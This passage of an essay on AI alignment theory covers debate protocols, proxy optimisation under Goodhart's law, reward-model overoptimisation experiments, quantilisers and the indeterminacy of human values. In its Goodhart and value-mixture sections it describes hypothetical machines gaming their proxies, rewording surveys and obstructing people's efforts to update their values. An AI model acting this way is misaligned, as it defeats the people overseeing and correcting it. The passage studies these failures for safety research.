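In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculate how little a judge has to read. Suppose a calculation consists of 1,048,576 simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of each one, and Bob gives the address of one that is wrong, which takes 20 binary digits. The judge reads the address, the result and the two inputs it came from, 23 digits in all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any question a debate can settle efficiently, the number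 of digits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This result is encouraging about the judge's time, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments.

### Letting Bob be unsure

Full written reasoning may be far too long even for a machine, so researchers have looked for ways to let Alice leave most of it out. The forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that Bob could test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem she claims to have solved. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes he has chosen and ask her whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He already knows the answer, and she can answer reliably only if she knows how to find factors. The post says this works in some cases and fails in others.

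Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a more general method in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that subclaim until a person can judge what remains. Alice gains points only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error.

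Suppose Alice presents Bob with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't identify the false one, so she will usually pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average gain from false claims over many questions, without needing vastly more computing power than she does. But their proof builds Bob's strategy with a method that requires the correct answers, which would take an impractical amount of computation to find. The proof shows that a good strategy exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. The computation Bob needs also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims at each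 step. With ten subclaims, the formula for it includes a factor of 2^30, about a billion.

Bob could also give low probabilities to true subclaims, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable, which means that small doubts about an argument's parts create only small doubts about its conclusion. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and each of the 40 has a 1% chance of being badly flawed. The expected number of flawed studies among them is 0.4. Ten would have to be flawed to remove the majority, and the chance of that is at most 0.4/10, or 4%, even if the flaws are connected. The doubt about the conclusion is therefore at most four times the doubt about each study.

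A proof with a hundred steps can be much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the proof is certain to fail. The total of a million numbers is also unstable, since one wrong number makes it false. With twenty levels of halving, prover-estimator debate might need about a million debates to produce a useful training signal, which is no better than choosing halves at random.

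The judge will tend to reject an unstable argument even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, and point out that an honest Alice needs to find only one stable argument. They suggest that machine-checked proofs could handle mathematical claims, leaving prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence. Sixty studies in a single step would be far too many for Bob, so Alice would have to present them in small groups, and every step that combined them would also have to be stable.

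The definition of stability has already needed one correction. According to a revised version of the proposal, dated July 2026, the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. The old definition used subclaims' probabilities conditional on other subclaims, whereas the new one uses each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

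### Do considered values divide into short judgments?

All these methods assume that short judgments can add up to the right answer, which may be false for people's considered values. Someone might come to value solitude by living alone for a year, or change her mind about forgiveness over decades of marriage. Rosa's copies each have only an hour, so they can discuss experiences like these but can't live through them. They also share her blind spots, so a million of them may overlook the same thing she would.

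Barnes and Christiano describe a similar limit for knowledge in general. People learn some things by reasoning step by step, and others by seeing many examples. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check in a reasonable time. A nurse with thirty years' experience might see at once that a new admissions procedure would humiliate patients, but be unable to break this judgment down into smaller observations that would convince Rosa.

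The judges may also start with mistaken moral views, and people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it would work for complex moral questions.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* replies to the general complaint that some thinking can't be divided into steps a person could judge. It relies on the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, meaning that the number of steps grows to at most some fixed power of the original number. If human judgment and the AI's thinking are both computations, the AI's thinking must have a version made of steps that people can judge, and that version can be at most polynomially longer than the original. But the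 post accepts that it could still be too long. For example, if the AI needs a million steps and the version for people needs the square of that, that version has a trillion steps.

This answers the objection in principle, but it loses the advantage that judgments people can make for themselves were supposed to have. A simulation of the nurse's brain would divide into tiny steps, and a judge could check whether each one followed the rules of the simulation. The judge would not be assessing whether the admissions procedure was humiliating. The checks could show that the machine had correctly worked out what the nurse would conclude, but they would give people no new reason to think that the nurse's conclusion was right.

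Stability creates another difficulty for moral questions. A mistake about one patient will rarely change a decision that depends on the total benefit to thousands, but a single mistake can reverse a decision that depends on whether anyone's rights have been violated. Prover-estimator debate may therefore handle the part of Dana's values concerned with total benefit much better than the part concerned with rights, and a machine trained this way could neglect rights because arguments about them are harder to win.

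Debaters can at least say when a question has no clear answer. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would have to find an advantage that settles the matter. A debater could also argue that Dana's values don't determine what to do when welfare and rights conflict. Judges would have to be careful about accepting such arguments, because debate would be useless if they always won.

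A more modest defence seems stronger. The hospital has to choose a budget this afternoon, and Rosa's judgment, with good assistance, may be a better guide than any available estimate of what the deliberators would say. Most of the relevant questions, such as how many patients each budget would help, don't require thousands of years of reflection. But someone who defends HCH on these grounds as an approximation to the deliberators' verdict still needs some reason to think the two would usually agree. If she means HCH to replace that verdict, she has chosen a different definition, and has to explain why the conclusions of many people with an hour each should take precedence over what they would think after much longer.

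## Optimising a cheap proxy within limits

Rosa's judgment may be the best available guide to one hospital budget, but a machine that makes thousands of choices a day can't ask her about each one. It needs a proxy, a quantity it can compute quickly and use in place of the specified target. For example, it could count the patients each option would help, or use a model trained to predict Rosa's answers. Any such proxy will sometimes be wrong, but people who favour this approach hope that a machine can still do a lot of good with one, as long as it doesn't optimise the proxy too hard.

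### Proxies with a proven limit on their error

For some targets, people can prove a limit on a proxy's error. In *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra study a quick method that ranks options by their total support against all the others. They prove that its ranking has at most five times as many disagreements with the voters as the best ranking under Kemeny's rule. *Rank Aggregation* (2015) notes that this method is the same as sorting by Borda score.

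A simpler method shows how to prove this without knowing the best ranking. Suppose the ballot closest to the best ranking differs from it on 10 pairs of options. If another voter's ballot differs from the best ranking on 30 pairs, the two ballots can differ from each other on at most 40. Added up over all the voters, the closest ballot has at most as many disagreements as the best ranking, plus 10 for each voter. Every ballot differs from the best ranking on at least 10 pairs, so the best ranking itself has at least 10 disagreements for each voter. The closest ballot therefore has at most twice as many disagreements as the best ranking. A program can find a ballot at least this good, without identifying the closest one, by scoring every ballot and keeping the one with the fewest disagreements.

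More elaborate methods do better. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) lists fast methods that stay within factors of 8/5 and 11/7, and a polynomial-time approximation scheme from 2007. The scheme can come within any chosen percentage of the best total, but it takes longer as the percentage shrinks.

These guarantees are most useful when the voters mostly agree. Sixty projects form 1,770 pairs, so five voters can have at most 8,850 disagreements with a ranking. If the best ranking has 100 disagreements, the Borda order has at most 500. If the best ranking has 2,000, the bound is 10,000, more than any ranking could have.

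The guarantees also concern the total number of disagreements, and a ranking with just one more disagreement than the minimum can put the wrong option first, as the Borda order did with the five voters. A designer who only wants to know the winner may therefore get little from them. Peters notes that deciding whether an option wins under Kemeny's rule is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

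Researchers could prove all this because Kemeny's rule is a formula, so they could compare it with each method for every possible set of ballots, but nobody can do the same for the hundred deliberators.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Machine learning mostly relies on proxies without such proofs. A reward model, for example, is a neural network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Developers then train a second model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model may be accurate on answers like the ones people compared, but this training moves the second model towards different answers, and no theorem bounds the reward model's error on those.

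Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional kind, the options with the highest scores tend to be ones whose errors raised their scores. Suppose the options' true values and the errors in their scores are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. An option that scores 4 points above average will then typically be only 2 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone and ends up with some tall people who play badly.

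With bell curves, a higher score still suggests a higher true value. This can change if very large errors are more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses scores that are the sum of a true value and an error. If both follow power laws and extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top-scoring options.

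In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds for ordinary options fails for extreme ones. A straight line can closely match a curve over a short stretch but diverge from it further out, and a wind gauge that works in a breeze may read too low in a hurricane.

The causal kind occurs when acting on a proxy breaks its connection with the goal. Exam marks usually reflect what pupils know, but a teacher can raise the marks without improving that knowledge, either by coaching pupils in exam technique or by altering the marks.

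In the adversarial kind, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill them for the reward.

All four could affect a machine that maximises patients' satisfaction scores. It might favour wards that were lucky in one survey, or prescribe far more painkillers than any doctor did when researchers tested the survey. It might reword the questions, or give ward managers a reason to fill in the forms themselves.

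### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy may accurately measure some of the things people care about and ignore the rest. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when this is harmful. In one of their examples, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People's utility is the sum of the four, but attention is limited, so their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

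Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each. The squares add up to 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100, and utility is 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, utility rises until all four numbers are 5 and their sum is 20. After that, further gains in the proxy lower utility. If diversity and well-being fall to 0, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, and utility is only 14.1, less than at the start. The proxy rises the whole time, from 2 to 14.1.

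Utility can't fall any further in this example if none of the numbers can go below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility can fall without limit under two conditions. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, if increasing any attribute uses up resources and each further increase adds less utility. (They also assume that the attributes' contributions to utility and to resource use add up.) The second is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. A robot that fully optimises a fixed proxy will then eventually push utility below any given level, whatever optimisation method it uses.

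For example, suppose two attributes, x and y, can add up to at most 2, and utility is −2^(−x) − 2^(−y). When both are 1, utility is −1. If the proxy is x alone, the robot might raise x to 5 and let y fall to −3, which gives a utility of about −8. With x at 12 and y at −10, utility is about −1,024. If utility were x + y, the first condition would fail, and utility would remain at 2 however the robot divided the resources.

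One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the robot keep everything the proxy leaves out exactly as it is. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to build a robot that leaves a large and partly unknown set of things unchanged.

The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. People include the attributes that currently matter most to them relative to the resources those attributes use, let the robot make a small change, and then choose again. This leads to steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly and never interferes with people's ability to update the proxy. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. But both approaches require people to know which attributes matter most to them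 at each step, and nobody knows this about the deliberators.

A proxy can also do harm by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can collect a large reward M by reaching its real goal, but then has to spend a very long time elsewhere. Suppose the proxy also rewards the agent for being in a useful position on the way, and staying there earns M/20 per step on average. If the agent has to spend 100 steps elsewhere after each visit to the goal, visiting it earns only about M/100 per step, so the agent scores highest on the proxy by never reaching the goal. Similarly, a hospital that gave its managers a little credit for money in the bank could end up saving for treatments it never provides.

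### How far developers can push a reward model

The best-known experiments on this problem are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human comparisons are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then optimised against these proxies, either by further training or by best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

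As Gao and colleagues increased the optimisation, the true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the true score followed the formula R = d(α − βd), where d measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and is back to 0 when d is 5. They chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

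Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour had about the same effect as stopping training early. Regressional failure with well-behaved errors would make the true score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but not fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that another kind of failure, or less well-behaved errors, must have been involved.

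Some newer training methods learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar overoptimisation with these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the standard. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, the best of N answers is on average at most σ√(2 log N) better than a typical one, where log is the natural logarithm. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so even somebody who learned everything possible from them could do no better than pick the best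 of 2M.

Usually only a fraction p of these answers are relevant to a particular question. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, about 6,000 answers are relevant, and the gain can't exceed about 4.2σ. To double this limit, developers would need 6,000⁴ relevant answers, or about 10¹⁵.

The amount of optimisation sets a second limit. A standard measure of how far behaviour has moved from its starting point is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, K (Gao and colleagues' d is its square root). The gain is at most σ√(2K). Picking the best of N answers uses a K of roughly log N, so Aouad and colleagues recommend allowing K to grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With a smaller K, developers waste some of their data, and with a larger one they risk overoptimising.

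Their experiment treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest true score that best-of-n reached. These peaks grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This quantity increases by only 40% when M rises from 600 to 300,000. The pattern persisted when they mislabelled about a third of the comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square-root formula.

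The models in this experiment are far smaller than today's leading systems, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences for later work. When the definition is unactionable, developers also can't collect a single comparison from the deliberators, and more comparisons from Rosa would only improve the model of Rosa.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed another way to limit optimisation, which she called a quantiliser. It starts with the actions people might ordinarily take, such as the plans a hospital's managers might propose, and the probability that they would choose each one. It ranks these plans by the proxy, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its ordinary probability.

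Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans and q is 0.01. The quantiliser chooses among the best 100, so each of these has a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/10,000. Since no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was, the expected harm is at most 100 times the ordinary level. For any q, the limit is 1/q times the ordinary level.

If one of the 10,000 plans would secretly do 1,000,000 units of damage and the rest are harmless, a manager who picks at random causes an expected 100 units. If the proxy ranks the harmful plan first, a machine that maximises the proxy causes the full 1,000,000. The quantiliser causes an expected 10,000.

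This limit holds for any kind of harm, even one that nobody can measure. A designer could apply it to the hundred deliberators without working out their verdict on any particular plan, as long as she had good reason to believe that ordinary actions do little harm by their standards. She could be wrong, since people have often discovered that something they considered normal was terrible. The limit is also useless if ordinary actions are already dangerous. If managers would cause a disaster one time in a hundred, a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 might cause one every time.

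The safety makes a quantiliser less useful. If the proxy scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve, the average score of a quantiliser's choice, in standard deviations above the ordinary average, is as follows.

| Fraction kept (q) | Limit on expected harm, compared with ordinary | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 3.37 |

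Each row after the second allows ten times as much harm as the one before, for a shrinking gain in the score. The factor of 1/q also limits how much more often the machine finds an exceptionally good plan, so a quantiliser is a poor tool for achieving things that people hardly ever achieve. If managers would think of a brilliant reform once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 will choose it at most once in 10,000.

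The limit also weakens quickly if the machine makes a series of choices this way. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each of which people take one time in a thousand. People would cause it once in a billion attempts. A quantiliser with a q of 0.01 could take each action one time in ten, and so cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts, which is a million times as often. A designer can avoid this by letting the machine choose a whole plan at once, but then it can respond to events only in ways the plan already includes.

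In the discussion of Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, one participant doubted that quantilisers would work at all, arguing that if every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms were ranked by how good it was, nearly all of the top 1% would still be worthless. Demski replied that a quantiliser chooses among actions, not arrangements of atoms, and that a robot sending random commands to its motors is unlikely to rearrange the planet. He thinks the method could keep a machine within familiar conditions if its own actions are the main thing that might take the world outside them, though he does not claim that this assumption is entirely reasonable.

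### Whether a mixture of targets is safe to maximise

Armstrong has argued that a machine can avoid Goodhart's law without holding back in this way if its designers tell it how unsure they are about the target. In one of his examples, a robot has to cross a room without running over a baby. If its designers only add a penalty for running over babies, it may crush some vases instead. Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as one example of the things people value, estimate how many unfamiliar objects people would also want to protect, and choose its route accordingly. It could also learn from people's corrections that they tend to underestimate this number.

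A machine like this weights many candidate utility functions by their plausibility and maximises the weighted average. Demski asks why this should be safe if maximising a single slightly wrong function is not. The average of several slightly wrong functions is also slightly wrong. It may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation, but he sees no reason to think it would withstand unlimited optimisation.

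He also points out that the machine may act against the true function even if it gives that function some weight. Suppose ten candidates each have a weight of 0.1 and score outcomes from 0 to 1. Plan A gets 0.7 from every candidate, so its average is 0.7. Plan B gets 1 from nine of them and 0 from the tenth, so its average is 0.9. The machine chooses plan B, even if the tenth candidate is the true one. The other candidates can outweigh the true one in this way unless its weight is more than 1/2.

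In a comment on his post, Demski gives the example of a machine that is unsure whether it should make paperclips or staples, and gives each possibility a weight of 50%. With enough wire for 100 of either, it expects a value of 50 whether it makes only paperclips, only staples or some of each, so it has no reason to divide the wire between them. Suppose it could also make objects that work as both. If it has enough wire for 60 of these, they are worth 60 and the machine will make them. But if they use more wire and it can make only 40, it will gamble on paperclips or staples and ignore the other possibility.

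Armstrong replied that the argument about weights assumes the true utility is roughly proportional to resources. If people's values are fragile, so that losing any one important thing would greatly reduce utility, the machine will avoid such losses even for candidates with low weights. In the paperclips and staples example, suppose the two candidate utilities are the square root of the number of paperclips and the square root of the number of staples. Making 100 paperclips then has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Making 50 of each gives a utility of about 7.1 under both candidates, so the expected value is also about 7.1, and the machine will divide the wire between them.

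This answers Demski's example, but the protection depends on how large the losses are compared with the other candidates' gains. Suppose the true candidate has a weight of 0.01 and would lose 100 units under some plan. The loss counts for 1 unit in the average. If the other candidates would each gain 2 units, their gains count for 1.98, and the machine goes ahead. If the loss were 1,000 units, it would count for 10 and the machine would stop. Somebody therefore has to decide how to compare losses under one candidate with gains under another. The average also guards against steep losses under false candidates, so the machine may use a lot of resources to protect things nobody values. Armstrong accepts some of this waste, partly because he thinks extra resources matter less to people the more they already have.

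Demski agreed that more assumptions were needed, but was reluctant to make them about resources. He saw more promise in the fact that the plausible candidates would all come from the same evidence about people, and so would agree about a lot. This would make it hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing the others. He doubted this was enough, because the machine would look for unusual plans, and the candidates are likely to disagree most about those.

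He also mentioned an alternative to the weighted average, in which the machine raises each candidate's rating to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Plan A would still get 0.7, but plan B would get 0, because one of its ratings is 0. This prevents the machine from sacrificing any candidate completely, but it could still come close. If plan B's rating on the tenth candidate were 0.05, the product would be 0.05^0.1, or about 0.74, and plan B would win again. Demski expected the proposal to have problems of its own.

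Another participant thought the machine would ask people for help whenever a plan scored very badly under a plausible candidate. Demski replied that the machine would put only limited resources into getting information, and that it might eventually be left with candidates it could not tell apart using any evidence it could get. This seems especially likely with an unactionable definition. Rosa can answer questions about what she wants now, but two candidates that both fit her answers might differ on what she would want after a thousand years of reflection.

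The true utility function may not be among the candidates. Armstrong answers that his research defines the right values as the result of a particular construction process, so a long enough list of candidates includes them by definition. Demski thought a practical machine might have to use a shorter list, and that people may not have an exact utility function to include.

He would also like such a machine to learn from its past mistakes. If options it rated above 0.99 have usually turned out to be worth about 0.5, it should lower its estimates for similar options, and an option rated 0.989 might become its first choice. In *Embedded Agency*, he had recommended ordinary Bayesian reasoning as a cure for regressional failures. He now thinks this is not fully reliable, because a Bayesian machine that starts from the wrong assumptions may never notice such a pattern. Even a machine that does notice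 can correct only the kinds of mistakes it has seen often enough, so mistakes in extreme cases would remain.

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong tries to show that a machine can benefit even from very little information about its proxy. If it knows only that the proxy contains an error, equally likely to be in either direction, the errors cancel out on average and it should maximise the proxy. But people usually also know that maximising the proxy would be worse than carrying on as normal. Suppose the normal policy has a proxy score and a true value of 1, and the best policy by the proxy scores 10. If the machine knows that the second policy is really worse than the first, then that policy's true value must be below 1, and the machine should not choose it.

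A commenter objected that the machine would find a different policy. If another policy scores 9 and the machine has no information about the error in that score, the policy's expected value is still 9, so the machine will choose it even though it may be just as bad. The commenter suggested assuming that every policy with too high a proxy score is worse than the normal policy. He thought this might lead to something interesting, or might just be a very complicated way of describing a machine that accepts a good enough score.

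## The view that an unusable definition settles nothing

A designer who calls Rosa's judgment or a satisfaction score a proxy assumes there is a right answer for it to approximate. Stuart Armstrong argues that people's values often have no right answer until somebody chooses a way of working them out. Some moral philosophers object instead that a principle nobody can apply has failed as a principle, even if it defines a right answer in every case.

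### The teapot and the football match

In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong compares the question of whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars with the question of who won the match between England and Argentina at the 1986 World Cup.

Nobody has searched that region of space closely enough to rule out a teapot, and any teapot there may have fallen into the sun by the time somebody does. But a probe in the right place today would find a teapot if there were one, so most people think the question has a definite answer, which is almost certainly no. In the football match, Diego Maradona scored with his hand, which is against the rules, but the referee allowed the goal. Argentina won 2–1, and without that goal the score would have been 1–1. Everybody knows the relevant facts, but people can still disagree about whether Argentina properly won, because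 the answer depends on what they mean by winning.

Armstrong thinks researchers often treat values like the teapot when they are more like the match. They write as if people had a true reward function, R, and present a method, P, for estimating it. He argues that in most cases they have only described P and would need a separate argument to show that R exists.

This affects what researchers do when P gives a strange result. If they believe in R, they will try to make P more accurate. If they regard P as a definition, they will ask whether it suits their purpose. For example, if "winning" means getting the official result, a team can win by breaking the rules when the referee isn't looking, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. Armstrong says that thinking this way helped him find problems in value-learning algorithms. He recommends it even to people who believe in objective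 moral truth, because nobody has yet defined that truth well enough for a method to converge on it.

A machine can also do harm by assuming that people already know R. Armstrong imagines a machine that asks a man what he really wants, and the man says he is sure he wants money. If the machine takes this as a report of his true reward function, it may simply maximise his money. A machine that expects to have to construct his values from partial preferences will ask more questions, such as whether he would still want money if he couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised him.

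The hundred deliberators' discussion is another candidate for P. Armstrong's argument leaves open that a completed definition would fix a verdict, but it casts doubt on whether that verdict would reveal what people truly value. A designer who chose fifty deliberators instead of a hundred might get a different verdict without making any factual mistake.

### A hundred simulated reflections

People's opinions can depend on seemingly irrelevant details, such as the order of questions. In an American survey from 1950 that Armstrong cites, only 36% of people agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, but 73% agreed when interviewers first asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer reflected people's real values, because many of them probably had no settled view.

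Armstrong applies the same idea to longer reflection. Suppose someone has never thought about population ethics, and a machine runs a hundred reasonable simulations of her learning about it, with small differences in how it presents the arguments. In 45 of them she ends up caring about total well-being, in 15 about average well-being, and in 40 she prefers a compromise. Armstrong stipulates that there is nothing more to discover about her potential opinions, so this is indeterminacy by the test that separated the committee's kinds of doubt.

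The designer still has to decide what the machine should do with these results. She could treat the person as a believer in total well-being, since that is the most common result. She could put the three views on a common scale and average them with weights of 45, 15 and 40, or with equal weights in case the less common views contain something important. Or she could use a smoothed minimum, which makes the machine avoid options that score very badly on any of the views. Suppose four policies are scored from 0 to 1 on each view, and the lowest score is used as a simple version of the smoothed minimum.

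| Policy | Total view | Average view | Compromise | Average weighted 45-15-40 | Equally weighted average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The total view alone favours policy A, the 45-15-40 weights favour B, equal weights favour C, and the lowest rating favours D. Armstrong considers all these methods valid, because nobody has defined how to resolve such a case. The machine can use the weights as if they were probabilities, as in Armstrong's dispute with Demski over mixtures, but no evidence will change them. A designer can get a definite answer by adding one of the methods to her definition, but that answer will partly reflect her choice.

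Armstrong admits that real designers will start with partial preferences and examples of good and bad behaviour in familiar situations, rather than neat percentages for three moral theories. They will have to extend those preferences and examples to unfamiliar situations. He compares this to training a neural network to recognise dogs from photographs that people have labelled. He and his colleagues consistently misidentified one photograph of a cat, so a good classifier would have to classify it differently from the people whose labels it was trained on. Somebody might also label a photograph of a friend as a dog because the friend is holding a sign that says his captors will release him if the photograph gets that label. The designers' choices of network, examples and tests all affect which photographs the classifier labels as dogs.

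### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete evidence about someone's behaviour would not by itself show what she values. They consider a machine that has been given a full description of what a person would do in every situation. The machine is used to explain this behaviour with a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and includes the person's biases.

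Suppose Rosa always takes the bus home instead of a taxi. She may want to save money and be good at doing so. She may want to waste money and be so bad at getting what she wants that she always does the opposite. Or she may want nothing and take the bus out of habit. Each explanation can include a planner that predicts everything she does, so further observation can't decide between them. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

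This also makes it hard for the machine to find a safe option. The machine's shortfall is the difference between the best possible result and the result it gets. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The explanation that Rosa wants nothing and just does what she does adds very little to that description, so it is close to the simplest possible. The explanation that she tries to waste money and always fails is about as simple as the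 explanation that she tries to save it and succeeds, because they differ only by a minus sign in the reward function and another in the planner. These results hold in any programming language where operations like changing a sign take little code.

For example, suppose Rosa's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, and explaining it as pure habit takes 1,000,200. A sensible account of her goals and weaknesses might take 1,050,000 bits, and the same account with the signs reversed 1,050,010. A standard way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. This would practically rule out the sensible account, and would favour it over its opposite only because of an arbitrary detail of the encoding.

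Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are longer, but they do not prove it. A sensible explanation would have to include the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and American and Indian observers have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

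One critic objected that a similar argument would show that computers have no files, since a complete physical simulation could predict everything a computer does without mentioning them. The comparison shows how little the theorem implies about whether people have values. Armstrong agrees that people can often tell what others want. He thinks they can because they share what he and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People don't learn these from behaviour alone, and he expects the assumptions to work badly in a world that AI has made unfamiliar.

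The result is a serious problem for ambitious value learning, which relies on behaviour. It matters less for the definition based on the hundred deliberators, which refers to the ranking they would announce. A machine could predict that announcement without deciding what anyone really wanted. But a designer who treats the announcement as an expression of the deliberators' values is making a normative assumption.

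### Would permanent indeterminacy waste the future?

Wei Dai objected that a machine whose values stayed indeterminate would spend resources on things people might value but don't. Suppose it divided its resources between the three views of population ethics in proportion to the simulations' results, and people's real values matched the total view. It would use 55% of its resources for something else, and over the whole future this could be an enormous loss. Dai also thought the machine might obstruct people's attempts to settle the question, because their answer could differ from the mixture it was maximising.

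Armstrong replied that some indeterminacy would always remain. He would rather accept a known loss than risk disaster by maximising a single candidate that turned out to be wrong. He was also working on other ways to construct people's values, which he thought might eventually leave only a little indeterminacy. Designers could then use the mixture for whatever remained.

In writing of "our real values", Dai assumes that there is something to discover, which Armstrong's example rules out. If the 45-15-40 split is final, a machine that acts on it wastes nothing by the standard of the person's real values, because she has no more definite values to satisfy. But nobody has run the simulations. If each one lasted ten thousand years instead of a few days, perhaps all hundred would end with the same view. Designers would then have mistaken an unfinished calculation for indeterminacy, and Dai's objection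 would apply in full. Armstrong's reply is therefore a better argument for caution than for giving up the search for an answer.

### Principles that people can use

The complaint from moral philosophy applies even when a definition gives a determinate answer. In 1989, James Hudson rejected the kind of utilitarianism that tells people to do whatever will actually produce the most utility. He accepted that it implies an answer about what to do, but complained that the answer is "practically unusable" because nobody can be confident which action will be best in the very long run.

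In *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions*, the philosopher Holly Smith points out that more familiar rules have the same problem. Someone who wants to avoid theft may not know whether the jacket he is about to put on in a restaurant is his own. Smith therefore tries to define precisely what makes a principle usable before asking whether a principle must be usable to be acceptable.

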